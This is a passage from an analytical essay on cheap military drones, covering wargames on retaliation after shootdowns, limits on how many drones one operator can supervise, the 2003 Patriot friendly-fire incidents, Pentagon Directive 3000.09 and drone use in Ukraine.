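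Reconnaissance flights are a clearer case of drones adding to activity and not just replacing crews. According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, American reconnaissance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in 2016 as in 2002. Crewed hours stayed roughly constant, so drones accounted for nearly all of the growth. Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq raised the demand for surveillance in those years, and no survey can establish how much of it commanders would have met with crewed aircraft if they had no drones. Still, these were large drones that cost millions of dollars each, and the military flew them for many hours despite their price.

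### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

The evidence on what happens after launch is more favourable to drones. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, argues that a government that loses a drone has less reason to weaken its rival and less anger to act on than one that loses a crew. He calls this theory "remote-controlled restraint". To test it in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five.

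Each team acted as a planning staff at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. The scenario was the same for all teams except that the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone for four of them and an MC-12 Liberty for the other three, with all four people aboard killed. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed the teams afterwards.

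| | Drone teams (4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to go into Katunia for wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Feared looking weak | 3 | 2 |

All four drone teams took the loss seriously. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed going to the United Nations, threatening sanctions, escorting the next drones with fighters, and threatening force if Katunia fired again. A third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher alert level and a new reconnaissance flight, and the last sent aircraft on a show of force. But the teams also joked about the drone having no crew, and one participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable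 asset".

No one on the crewed-aircraft teams joked, and an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams looked for limited targets. One chose military hangars to keep casualties low. Another planned to strike forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. The third argued over whether to position forces first and wait, but overruled the member who wanted to wait and decided to strike a single missile site from friendly airspace.

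Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven games are too few for statistical conclusions, but the split was clean. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35. As a check, he gave a similar story to 158 US military officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They also favoured tougher responses for a crewed aircraft when the pilot was captured or rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

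The games had other limits. They were one-sided, so Katunia could never answer a strike or take advantage of a mild response. Players knew that nobody would die because of a bad decision. They were all soldiers or defence staff working for the American side, whereas a president would also think about voters. The most important limit for attritable drones is that each team lost only one aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring harsher responses, especially from a country whose small fleet is running out. One team had already threatened to use force after the next attack, and its fighter escorts would have put crews back within range of the missiles.

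Restraint can also invite more shootdowns, because an opponent who expects no retaliation has less reason to hold fire. Lin-Greenberg found this in another wargame. CSIS heard much the same from current and former operators and officials, who largely agreed that a ship's commander in international waters would be quicker to fire on an approaching drone than on a crewed plane. This is partly because a fighter can warn off a pilot by flying close, but a drone's distant operator may not feel threatened or even see the fighter. The defender then has few options short of firing.

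Lin-Greenberg has since combined both halves of the argument in a book. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) reports a talk Lin-Greenberg gave about it in February 2026. He agrees with critics that drones create a moral hazard, because leaders who risk no personnel will start confrontations more easily. He also holds that those confrontations are less likely to escalate, making conflict more frequent but generally milder. The games directly support the claim about escalation. They provide little evidence about how readily leaders start confrontations, since every team began with an aircraft that somebody else had already sent.

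### Shootdowns in 2015, 2018 and 2019

Two incidents on the Turkish-Syrian border in 2015 closely resemble the experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The cases also differ in deniability, because a government can disown a drone. CNAS still described the drone as only "presumed" Russian, whereas a captured or dead pilot would have left little doubt. Deniability makes it easier to stay silent, and may partly explain the calm that Lin-Greenberg attributes to lower costs and weaker anger.

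Iran's shootdown of a US Navy drone in June 2019 is better evidence of how price affects retaliation. The drone cost $130 million, more than seven times as much as the $17 million MC-12 in the wargames. President Trump said publicly that a crew aboard would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. If price mattered most, the United States should have responded more strongly than the wargame teams did to the loss of the MC-12. This is one case, decided by one president, but it suggests that the absence of a crew can restrain retaliation even when the drone is expensive.

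The incident that fits worst began on 10 February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel said the drone was armed. It also sent eight jets against Iranian targets in Syria, including the base from which the drone had flown. Syrian missiles hit one jet on the way back, and its two pilots ejected and survived. Israel then attacked another 12 Iranian and Syrian targets.

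Part of this matches the officers' answers in Lin-Greenberg's survey, since the wider round of strikes followed the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilots survived. But his theory is about the side that loses the drone, and here the side that the drone had flown towards escalated. A country may accept losing its own drones even when its neighbour is alarmed to find them overhead. If the commander at the river sends a drone across a border by mistake, American tolerance for lost drones does not prevent retaliation, because the country across the border decides whether to retaliate.

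CSIS noticed a related gap between what people say and what they would do. Most of its participants first said they would treat an attack on a drone like an attack on a crewed aircraft, which is consistent with the American policy of classing military drones as military aircraft. As the discussion went on, they began to distinguish between the two, and they disagreed on how to respond to foreign drones. Opponents could therefore reach different conclusions about the consequences of shooting down a drone, depending on whether they read the official policy or study American behaviour.

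### What price adds once the crew is gone

None of these experiments varies the price of a drone while holding everything else constant. In the wargames, a Predator cost just over $4 million and a crewed MC-12 cost $17 million, so price and crew varied together, though the crewed-aircraft teams never mentioned cost. A Predator costs more than a hundred times as much as a $35,000 one-way drone. The remark about a "mostly disposable asset" suggests that low value made the loss easier to bear. So does an Army officer's comment that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify a raid or a strike to keep it out of enemy hands. By that reasoning, putting a secret sensor on a cheap airframe could restore some of the pressure to escalate.

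Research on cost does not fill the gap. In *Looking back to look forward*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald separate economic cost from political cost. Lower economic cost gives a force mass, firepower and resilience, while lower political cost lets a state manage escalation and public support. This is the same distinction as between *D* and *H*, but they draw it from past conflicts and do not test it on decision-makers. In *Prone to Drone*, Shelby lists financial savings among the attractions of drones, but his hypothesis is that the public will support force more readily because it perceives less risk. To test the effect of price separately from risk to a crew, researchers could tell some officers that an uncrewed aircraft costs $35,000 and others that it costs $20 million, then ask whether they would send it and what they would do if an enemy destroyed it.

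The nearest thing to evidence on cost is American soldiers' reluctance to fly small drones. For years the US Army classed every drone as "nonexpendable property", whatever its size or price. Losing one, even in combat, triggered a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss, or FLIPL, and soldiers could have their pay docked. A stray branch or a broken radio link was enough to bring a drone down. Colonel Nick Ryan, who managed the Army's drone requirements, said in Breaking Defense's *US Army takes on most effective counter-drone system yet* (October 2024) that soldiers nicknamed one model "the flying FLIPL" and never wanted to fly it, because if it crashed they had to join a long search on foot or face the paperwork.

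The threat of a penalty for losing a drone can therefore keep it on the ground. The account is limited evidence, however, because it rests largely on one officer's description and does not count the flights that soldiers avoided. Soldiers worried about a penalty they would bear themselves, not about the drone's price, since the investigation was the same for a cheap drone as for an expensive one. A commander who loses thirty drones from the unit's supplies does not pay for them, so a high price may restrain that commander less than a small personal liability restrains a private.

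The hesitation did not clearly prevent any harm, either. Many of the small drones the Army was then giving its squads and platoons were for scouting. A soldier who leaves one in its case to avoid crashing it can't use it to find out that the vehicle behind the trees is an ambulance. Fear of an investigation discourages flights that would prevent a mistaken strike as much as flights that would cause one. In the terms used earlier, it removes slack for stopping a mistaken strike along with slack for completing the mission.

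Army leaders wanted to replace the investigation with a signed memo for drones under 55 pounds, and in 2024 Ryan's office thought this change might take two or three years. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to 'unleash' use of small drones in new memo* reports that Hegseth's memorandum ordered it within one year. In the same article, a colonel in the 3rd Infantry Division describes planning for attack drones as a "type of ammunition", with a standard number for each kind of operation. By February 2026 Ryan was saying that investigations should no longer worry soldiers or their commanders. According to Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* (2026), the Army had still not decided whether to label the drones attritable, consumable, expendable or durable.

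Ryan did not give flying hours from before and after the change, which would show how much the fear had mattered. He did mention that a soldier can carry only so much, a limit that no accounting rule can remove. He wondered whether a rucksack would hold 20 attack drones or only about five.

### More incidents or milder ones

If cheap drones lead to more shootdowns and each shootdown is less likely to cause retaliation, the total could go up or down. Take a country that loses two crewed aircraft a year to an opponent and has a 30% chance of retaliating each time. Replacing them with drones that it sends out more freely might raise the losses to eight. These figures are illustrative:

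| | Shootdowns a year | Chance of retaliation for each | Expected retaliations a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 51% |
| Drones, low estimate | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 34% |
| Drones, high estimate | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 57% |

The break-even point is 7.5%, since 8 × 0.075 = 0.6. Drones reduce the expected number of retaliations only if the number of shootdowns rises by a smaller factor than the chance of retaliation falls. If that chance falls sixfold, from 30% to 5%, the country could lose up to 12 drones a year without expecting more retaliations than before. If it lost 100, the chance of retaliation for each would have to stay below 0.6%. None of the studies can show whether the real figure is 5%, 10% or 0.6%, and whether a force of thousands of drones would reduce retaliation depends on that figure.

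The CNAS survey gives a rough idea of how narrow the margin might be. Its three questions form a chain, from sending an aircraft to shooting it down to retaliating. Treating the shares who approved as if they were probabilities, and multiplying them, gives the following for the American public:

- drone: 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23 ≈ 8.6%
- crewed aircraft: 0.42 × 0.45 × 0.64 ≈ 12.1%

The figures in the AFCEA summary give 11.4% for drones and 14.8% for crewed aircraft. In both versions, greater willingness to send and shoot down drones offsets much of the advantage from restraint in retaliating, but the drone figure is still about a quarter lower. The result is based on survey approval rather than the probability of an act, so it is not a forecast, but it does show that 30 to 40% more occasions for sending drones would cancel the advantage. American reconnaissance hours rose ninefold after 2002, but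 mostly over opponents with weak air defences, so shootdowns may not have risen in proportion.

Counting retaliations also treats them all as equal. If the response to a lost drone does half as much damage as the response to a lost crew, the 0.8 in the high estimate is equivalent to 0.4, and drones again lead to less retaliatory damage than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects this result when he describes conflicts as more frequent but milder. The Israeli case is a reason for caution, because a mild first exchange can endanger crewed aircraft and lead to a more severe second one.

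The table's last assumption is that the eighth loss provokes no more anger than the first, which Lin-Greenberg doubts. If the chance of retaliation starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each further loss, eight losses give 0.36 expected retaliations and sixteen give 1.36, so doubling the losses almost quadruples the expected number. A country with a large stock may mind each loss less, and its chance of retaliating may rise more slowly. It also has enough drones to keep sending them after the sixteenth loss.

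## Human supervision when drones outnumber operators

A country with thousands of cheap drones will usually run short of trained operators and radio links before it runs short of airframes. Commanders then turn to one-to-many control, in which one operator controls several drones. How many strikes a person still reviews depends on how long each review takes and on what the drones do when no operator is free.

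### What runs out before the drones do

Richard Drake argues for one-to-many control in *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Drake has run the British arm of Anduril, a company that sells what he recommends. The US Navy was relying on Anduril's Lattice software when its drone boats failed in an exercise. RUSI credits Drake only as a guest contributor, so a reader could easily miss his link to the company.

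Drake points out that most attritable drones need at least one operator each, and that older, larger drones can need 150 to 200 people, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. He says training one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. He also quotes two RUSI analysts who found that a drone needs new software, sensors or radios every six to twelve weeks to stay ahead of enemy countermeasures. If a brigade wants a thousand drones in the air at once, with one operator each, and every operator spends two working days learning an update every six weeks, about 67 operators will be in training on an average working day.

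Radio bandwidth is just as scarce. If a unit's network carries 20 megabits a second and each video feed uses two, only ten drones can send video at once, no matter how many the unit has. The Navy ran into this limit when Starlink struggled to carry the data for several uncrewed boats.

Under Drake's model, the operator stops flying and instead gives the drones tasks, such as searching an area or investigating a track. Software handles the routes and keeps the drones apart, while the operator authorises attacks and changes the plan. Fewer people then have to work near the front, where their radio signals reveal their position. Drake also describes packages in which one drone finds a target, another confirms it and a third strikes. The confirming drone would add slack for stopping a mistaken strike, provided it carries a different sensor or views the target from a different angle.

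He keeps a person in charge of authorising attacks but does not say how many drones one person can handle or how long an authorisation takes. The software may also not be ready for large numbers of drones. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, concluded that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement", drawing on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian specialists.

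### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle "fan-out". The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it in 2003:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Here *NT* is neglect time, how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and *IT* is interaction time, how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. The 1 counts the vehicle the operator is currently instructing. If a drone can patrol the riverbank alone for four and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle 270 / 30 + 1 = 10 drones. An autopilot that doubles the neglect time raises the figure to 19 without the need to train another operator, which is the gain Drake hopes for.

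The formula overestimates how many drones an operator can manage, because it assumes that a person can switch between drones without losing time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting while the operator deals with others, assesses the situation, or fails to notice that a vehicle needs help. In their 2008 simulation study, these delays cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest cause. Capacity still fell by 36% when the vehicles carried on unless the operator objected. By those percentages, the operator with ten drones could manage six in the better case and three in the worse.

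Experiments with people have found similar numbers when each vehicle needs its own decision. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly at 16. They also proposed that, in other jobs too, people begin to make markedly worse decisions once they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

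In the final field experiment of DARPA's OFFSET swarm programme, in 2021, one operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues later estimated the workload of people commanding more than 100 vehicles in the programme. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions.

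These results are consistent with the missile study because the tasks were different. The OFFSET commanders ordered groups of drones to do things such as surround a building, and the software divided up the work. Nobody had to examine 130 targets and approve an attack on each. One person may well be able to send a hundred drones across a river but judge only a few of the vehicles they find there.

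Fan-out is also a poor guide to supervising strikes because it averages demands on the operator over time. Patrolling drones need attention at different moments, but attacking drones tend to arrive together, often on purpose, since a simultaneous attack is harder to shoot down.

### Forty drones in four minutes

Suppose the commander at the river sends 40 drones, and all of them reach their targets within four minutes. An operator needs 30 seconds to check each drone's target, so two operators can make 16 checks in that time, leaving 24 drones unchecked. Checking all 40 would take five operators. Even 16 checks is optimistic, because it assumes that both operators work without a pause. If they stay below the 70% warning level, each has at most 168 seconds, enough for five checks, and 30 drones go unchecked.

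The 24 drones must do something, and somebody has to decide in advance what that is. They can strike anyway, wait for an operator or abort. To compare the three rules, suppose that each drone has a 5% chance of heading for the wrong object and that an operator who checks it always notices. The average results are:

| Rule for the 24 unchecked drones | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Drones that don't strike |
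|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 38 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wait for a check | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Abort | 15.2 | 0 | 24.8 |

The operators, their skill and their equipment are the same in every row, so the default rule alone determines whether the force makes 15 correct strikes or 38, and whether it hits anything by mistake.

Waiting seems best because it could let the operators check all 24 remaining drones, but that takes another six minutes. In that time the targets may leave, or the enemy may shoot down the circling drones. If the batteries last only three more minutes, the operators can check twelve drones, and the other twelve still have to strike or abort. Waiting therefore postpones that choice for any drone the operators don't reach in time.

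Aborting gives up 22.8 correct strikes to prevent 1.2 wrong ones, or 19 correct strikes for each wrong one prevented. On these numbers, aborting is the better choice only if hitting a wrong object is more than 19 times as bad as failing to hit a correct one. Many commanders would accept that ratio if the wrong object were an ambulance full of patients, but they might not if friendly troops were about to be overrun.

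The drones are cheap enough that their price hardly affects this choice. If all 24 aborted drones crash in empty fields, the loss at $35,000 each is $840,000. Aborting 24 cruise missiles at $2 million each would waste $48 million, and someone would have to justify the expense. A drone built to be lost is therefore cheap to abort compared with other single-use weapons. It has no such advantage over a reusable armed aircraft, whose crew or operator can fly home without firing the missile.

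Commanders still have reasons to resist an abort rule, most obviously that it seems to make mass pointless. With two operators, the force can make at most sixteen strikes in four minutes, whether it sends forty drones or four hundred. A commander who asked for forty strikes will see 24 wasted sorties and press for a different default, but one who wanted sixteen can treat the other 24 drones as spares. If the enemy shot down any 24 of the forty, one drone would remain for each check the operators have time to make. An abort rule is compatible with using cheap drones as slack for completing the mission, but it conflicts with using them to multiply strikes, which is what many buyers of mass want.

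Jamming creates a stronger pressure to reduce human supervision. If every drone aborts when it loses its link, an enemy with a good jammer can stop the whole attack. In War on the Rocks, an official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in 2023 recalls that the war in Ukraine showed a need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can cut off remotely piloted ones. Some drones in Ukraine already guide themselves over the last stretch for that reason.

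A rule can separate these situations. A drone that loses its link after an operator has checked its target could continue to that target, while one that loses it earlier would abort. Jamming in the last kilometre would then achieve little against the sixteen checked drones, though jamming farther out would still work. The rule's weakness is that an ambulance may drive up after the check. Aborting also has to be safe. An armed drone comes down when its battery runs out, and it endangers anyone who finds it unless its warhead disarms itself.

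Using the sixteen checks better would help under any rule. Drake wants software to flag the cases that need a person. If it sent the most doubtful targets to the operators first, they would catch a larger share of the mistakes than the share of targets they check. This works for a blurred picture that the software rates as uncertain, but not for the shared fault that makes a drone mistake a tractor for a tank with 99% confidence, because the software would put that tractor at the back of the queue.

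### Two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003

The table assumes that an operator who looks at a wrong target always notices the mistake. The US Army's Patriot air defence system provides the best-documented evidence that this assumption can be badly wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, with operators at the controls both times.

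The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings the following year, and they give this sequence:

1. The Patriot computer tracked the descending Tornado and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that class were very broad.
2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.
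3. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and lacked the wider picture of the air traffic.
4. The crew believed that the supposed missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had given less attention to false alarms.
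5. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

On 2 April, missiles from a battery hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because radars were interfering with each other. The launchers were on standby, so the system could not fire. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to bring them to ready as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers became available.

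On paper, both systems had a human in control. In the first case, the crew approved the computer's mistake at the hold-fire check. In the second, an officer removed the last barrier to firing without intending to authorise a shot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense against heavy missile attacks, which leave no time for debate. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so the two aircraft accounted for 18% of the 11 engagements.

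The same record looks much better when measured against all the chances for a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and around 60 Patriot units were deployed. If every unit had been able to see every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million occasions to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and about one in 1.2 million ended in a shootdown. No unit saw every flight, so the true rate was higher, but there was still only about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties.

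Both figures are correct. A tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong shots because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Drones over a busy road would face a similar imbalance. If they pass 10,000 civilian vehicles and nine tanks, hit all the tanks, and mistake one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a tank, they will make nine correct strikes and two wrong ones, so again 18% of strikes will be wrong. That share could not be inferred from a test result of 99.98% accuracy on civilian vehicles alone.

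Automation bias is the readiness to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, about 65% followed it.

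Trained crews may behave differently from students in a laboratory, since experience seems to matter. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew a lot relied on it less. Training drone operators is therefore a safety measure, but Hegseth's memorandum has removed the minimum standards that the American services shared for small drones.

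With the 59% figure, the operators in the forty-drone example stop only about 0.5 of the 0.8 wrong strikes expected among the sixteen drones they check. A default rule of aborting stops all 1.2 wrong strikes expected among the 24 drones that nobody checks, so on these assumptions it prevents more than twice as many mistakes as the operators do.

Patriot was expensive, and each crew supervised only one system. Even so, the crews had too little time and information, and they trusted the screen too much. An operator with twenty drones would face those conditions more often than an operator with one.

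### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, and the 2023 revision was its first major update, according to his annotated edition for CNAS, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers armed systems from design to use in the field. Its best-known requirement, for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not specify how many drones one person may supervise or how long a check must last.

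It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must have controls that trained people can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must test each system realistically against an enemy who adapts, and must test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

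The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the Under Secretary for research at the first stage and the one for acquisition at the second. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on who selects the target and what the weapon is for:

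| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Munition that an operator steers by hand | None; the directive does not apply |
| Drone that attacks only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous system that defends bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects | Not required |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Required twice |
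| Approved autonomous weapon with substantially different software, targets or surroundings | Required again if the changes go beyond the earlier approval |

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can stop the attack. The drone in the fourth row is therefore not exempt from the review. So the default rule in the forty-drone example has legal consequences too. Drones that choose their own targets and strike when no operator is free are autonomous weapons and need the review, while drones that abort unless an operator selects the target are semi-autonomous and don't.

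A third option requires neither the review nor the check: an operator can select all forty targets before launch, and the drones can then fly to them without further approval. The directive treats such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, so it does not require the 30-second look just before impact. Commanders and their rules of engagement determine whether an operator takes that look.

The exemption in the third row covers Patriot-style defences if an operator supervises them, they target objects, and the attack leaves little time to respond or comes in large numbers. The exemption is understandable because missiles must be intercepted quickly. But the best-known failures of human supervision happened in this category, where the directive requires the least senior approval.

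The directive has no price threshold or weight limit, so a $500 quadcopter that hunts for tanks by itself needs the same two approvals as a $20 million aircraft. The directive also requires the services to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, even those with no requirement to survive combat, and regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Hegseth's decision to count small drones as consumables therefore doesn't exempt them from testing. If the services retrain software overnight, as he wants, they must still test what has changed, though a unit near the front will find it hard to do both in one night.

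The directive does not cover unarmed scouts or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The second exemption could include many of the small drones that pilots fly into vehicles by camera. Adding software that picks its own targets would bring a hand-guided munition back under the rules.

The directive has a gap on jamming. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable to choose targets that no authorised operator had selected if they lost contact. The 2023 version drops that sentence, though much of its effect survives because a weapon with any mode for choosing its own targets no longer counts as semi-autonomous. But the directive has no explicit instruction for designers of autonomous drones on what a lost link should trigger. They have only the general requirement that a drone stop or ask its operator when it can't keep within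 its limits, and it can't ask without a link.

The Department of Defense does not require drones to abort by default in other situations either. It says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. A commander with a reviewed and approved system could set the 24 drones to strike and still comply.

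It is unclear how much the review restrains anyone. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had granted waivers. The first explanation would fit the War on the Rocks article's account that many people in the Pentagon mistakenly thought the original directive banned autonomous weapons.

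The directive also requires the services to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials told the office that projects did not always closely follow the guidelines. Some of those projects involved target recognition, which is used to tell a tank from a tractor, for example.

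### The overdue revision

President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text was still the latest available. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and there may be unpublished changes.

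The White House order calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, but it also calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct a system. A force could meet the first aim by buying more drones, but it would need more operators or fewer simultaneous strikes to meet the second.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His questions included how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops by mistake, and whether the department had studied the chance that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an incident to turn allies against hosting American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). A Senate panel approved its own rules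 that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic made "fully autonomous weapons" a public issue, because the company refused to let its models power them. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's existing categories are sound but their boundaries are too vague for companies, Congress or commanders to apply. The phrase about appropriate human judgement has no agreed definition, which American diplomats said in 2016 was deliberate because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation.

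The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* raises the more basic difficulty that many existing weapons fit several of the definitions, depending on their operating mode. This matters because people can lose track of what a system will do in its current mode, as those involved in the second Patriot shootdown seem to have done. Clearer wording would not satisfy Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons.

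Tan's most useful example concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may select instead of individual targets. The directive allows a particular formation of tanks, for instance, but not tanks in general. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm at a formation that a scout spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the original selection still covers each tank, the drones are semi-autonomous and may hunt them down one by one. If the selection lapsed when the formation broke up, the drones are now searching for targets on their own, and the brigade has used an autonomous weapon that nobody reviewed.

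The answer matters greatly for one-to-many control. If an operator can approve a whole formation with one check, all forty drones need only 30 seconds and the shortage of operators disappears, but an operator who must approve every scattered tank can still make only eight checks in four minutes. The duty to respect limits of time and area offers a partial solution, since a commander could let the approval expire after ten minutes or two kilometres, when the drones would have to stop or request new approval. But the directive sets no maximum for either limit, so another commander could choose a day and a province.

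## Restraint in wars fought with cheap drones

Russia and Ukraine already use cheap drones in numbers that the Pentagon is still planning for. A pilot usually watches the target through the drone's camera and decides whether to attack. The war is therefore a good test of how low prices affect restraint while people still control the weapon. It offers less evidence about drones that choose their own targets.

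### Production, losses and hits

Davis (2025) writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year. One Ukrainian firm builds more than 30,000 a month, while all American factories together make 50,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline of Powers's (2026) report on the announcement, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, is wrong because the ministry counted purchases, not production, and growth to 3.7 times the earlier level is a rise of 270%.

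Monthly losses are harder to establish. Ukrainian forces shot down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026, or about 770 a day (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). That figure excludes drones that crashed or blew up on their targets. Small Wars Journal's estimate that Ukraine itself uses more than 10,000 drones a month now looks far too low. Units had ordered about 80,000 drones and jamming systems with reward points by autumn 2025, and more than 500,000 drones by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. That increase works out to over 40,000 a month through one purchasing channel. Orders don't measure losses directly, but units would probably not keep ordering at that rate if they lost only 10,000 a month.

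None of these counts shows what share of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by camera, reach their targets. Davis assumes a success rate of one in ten to compare costs. *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* (Mills, 2026) reports that Ukraine confirmed hits on nearly 820,000 Russian targets in 2025. At one in ten, those hits would have taken about 8.2 million drones, twice the annual output that Davis gives. Either more than a tenth of the drones succeeded, or reusable drones made many of the hits. Dividing the hits by the output gives about one in five, but that isn't a reliable success rate either, because the output includes scout drones and several drones may attack one target.

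The results are better documented. Ukraine's defence ministry attributes 302,000 Russian casualties between 1 January and 25 October 2026 to drones, about 1,000 a day (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). Monthly totals ranged from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. Officials checked each strike on video, but Ukraine is a party to the war, and its casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded. In February, Ukrainian commanders credited strike drones with 60 to 70% of all hits on Russian targets (Military Times, 2026).

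### When another unit can take over

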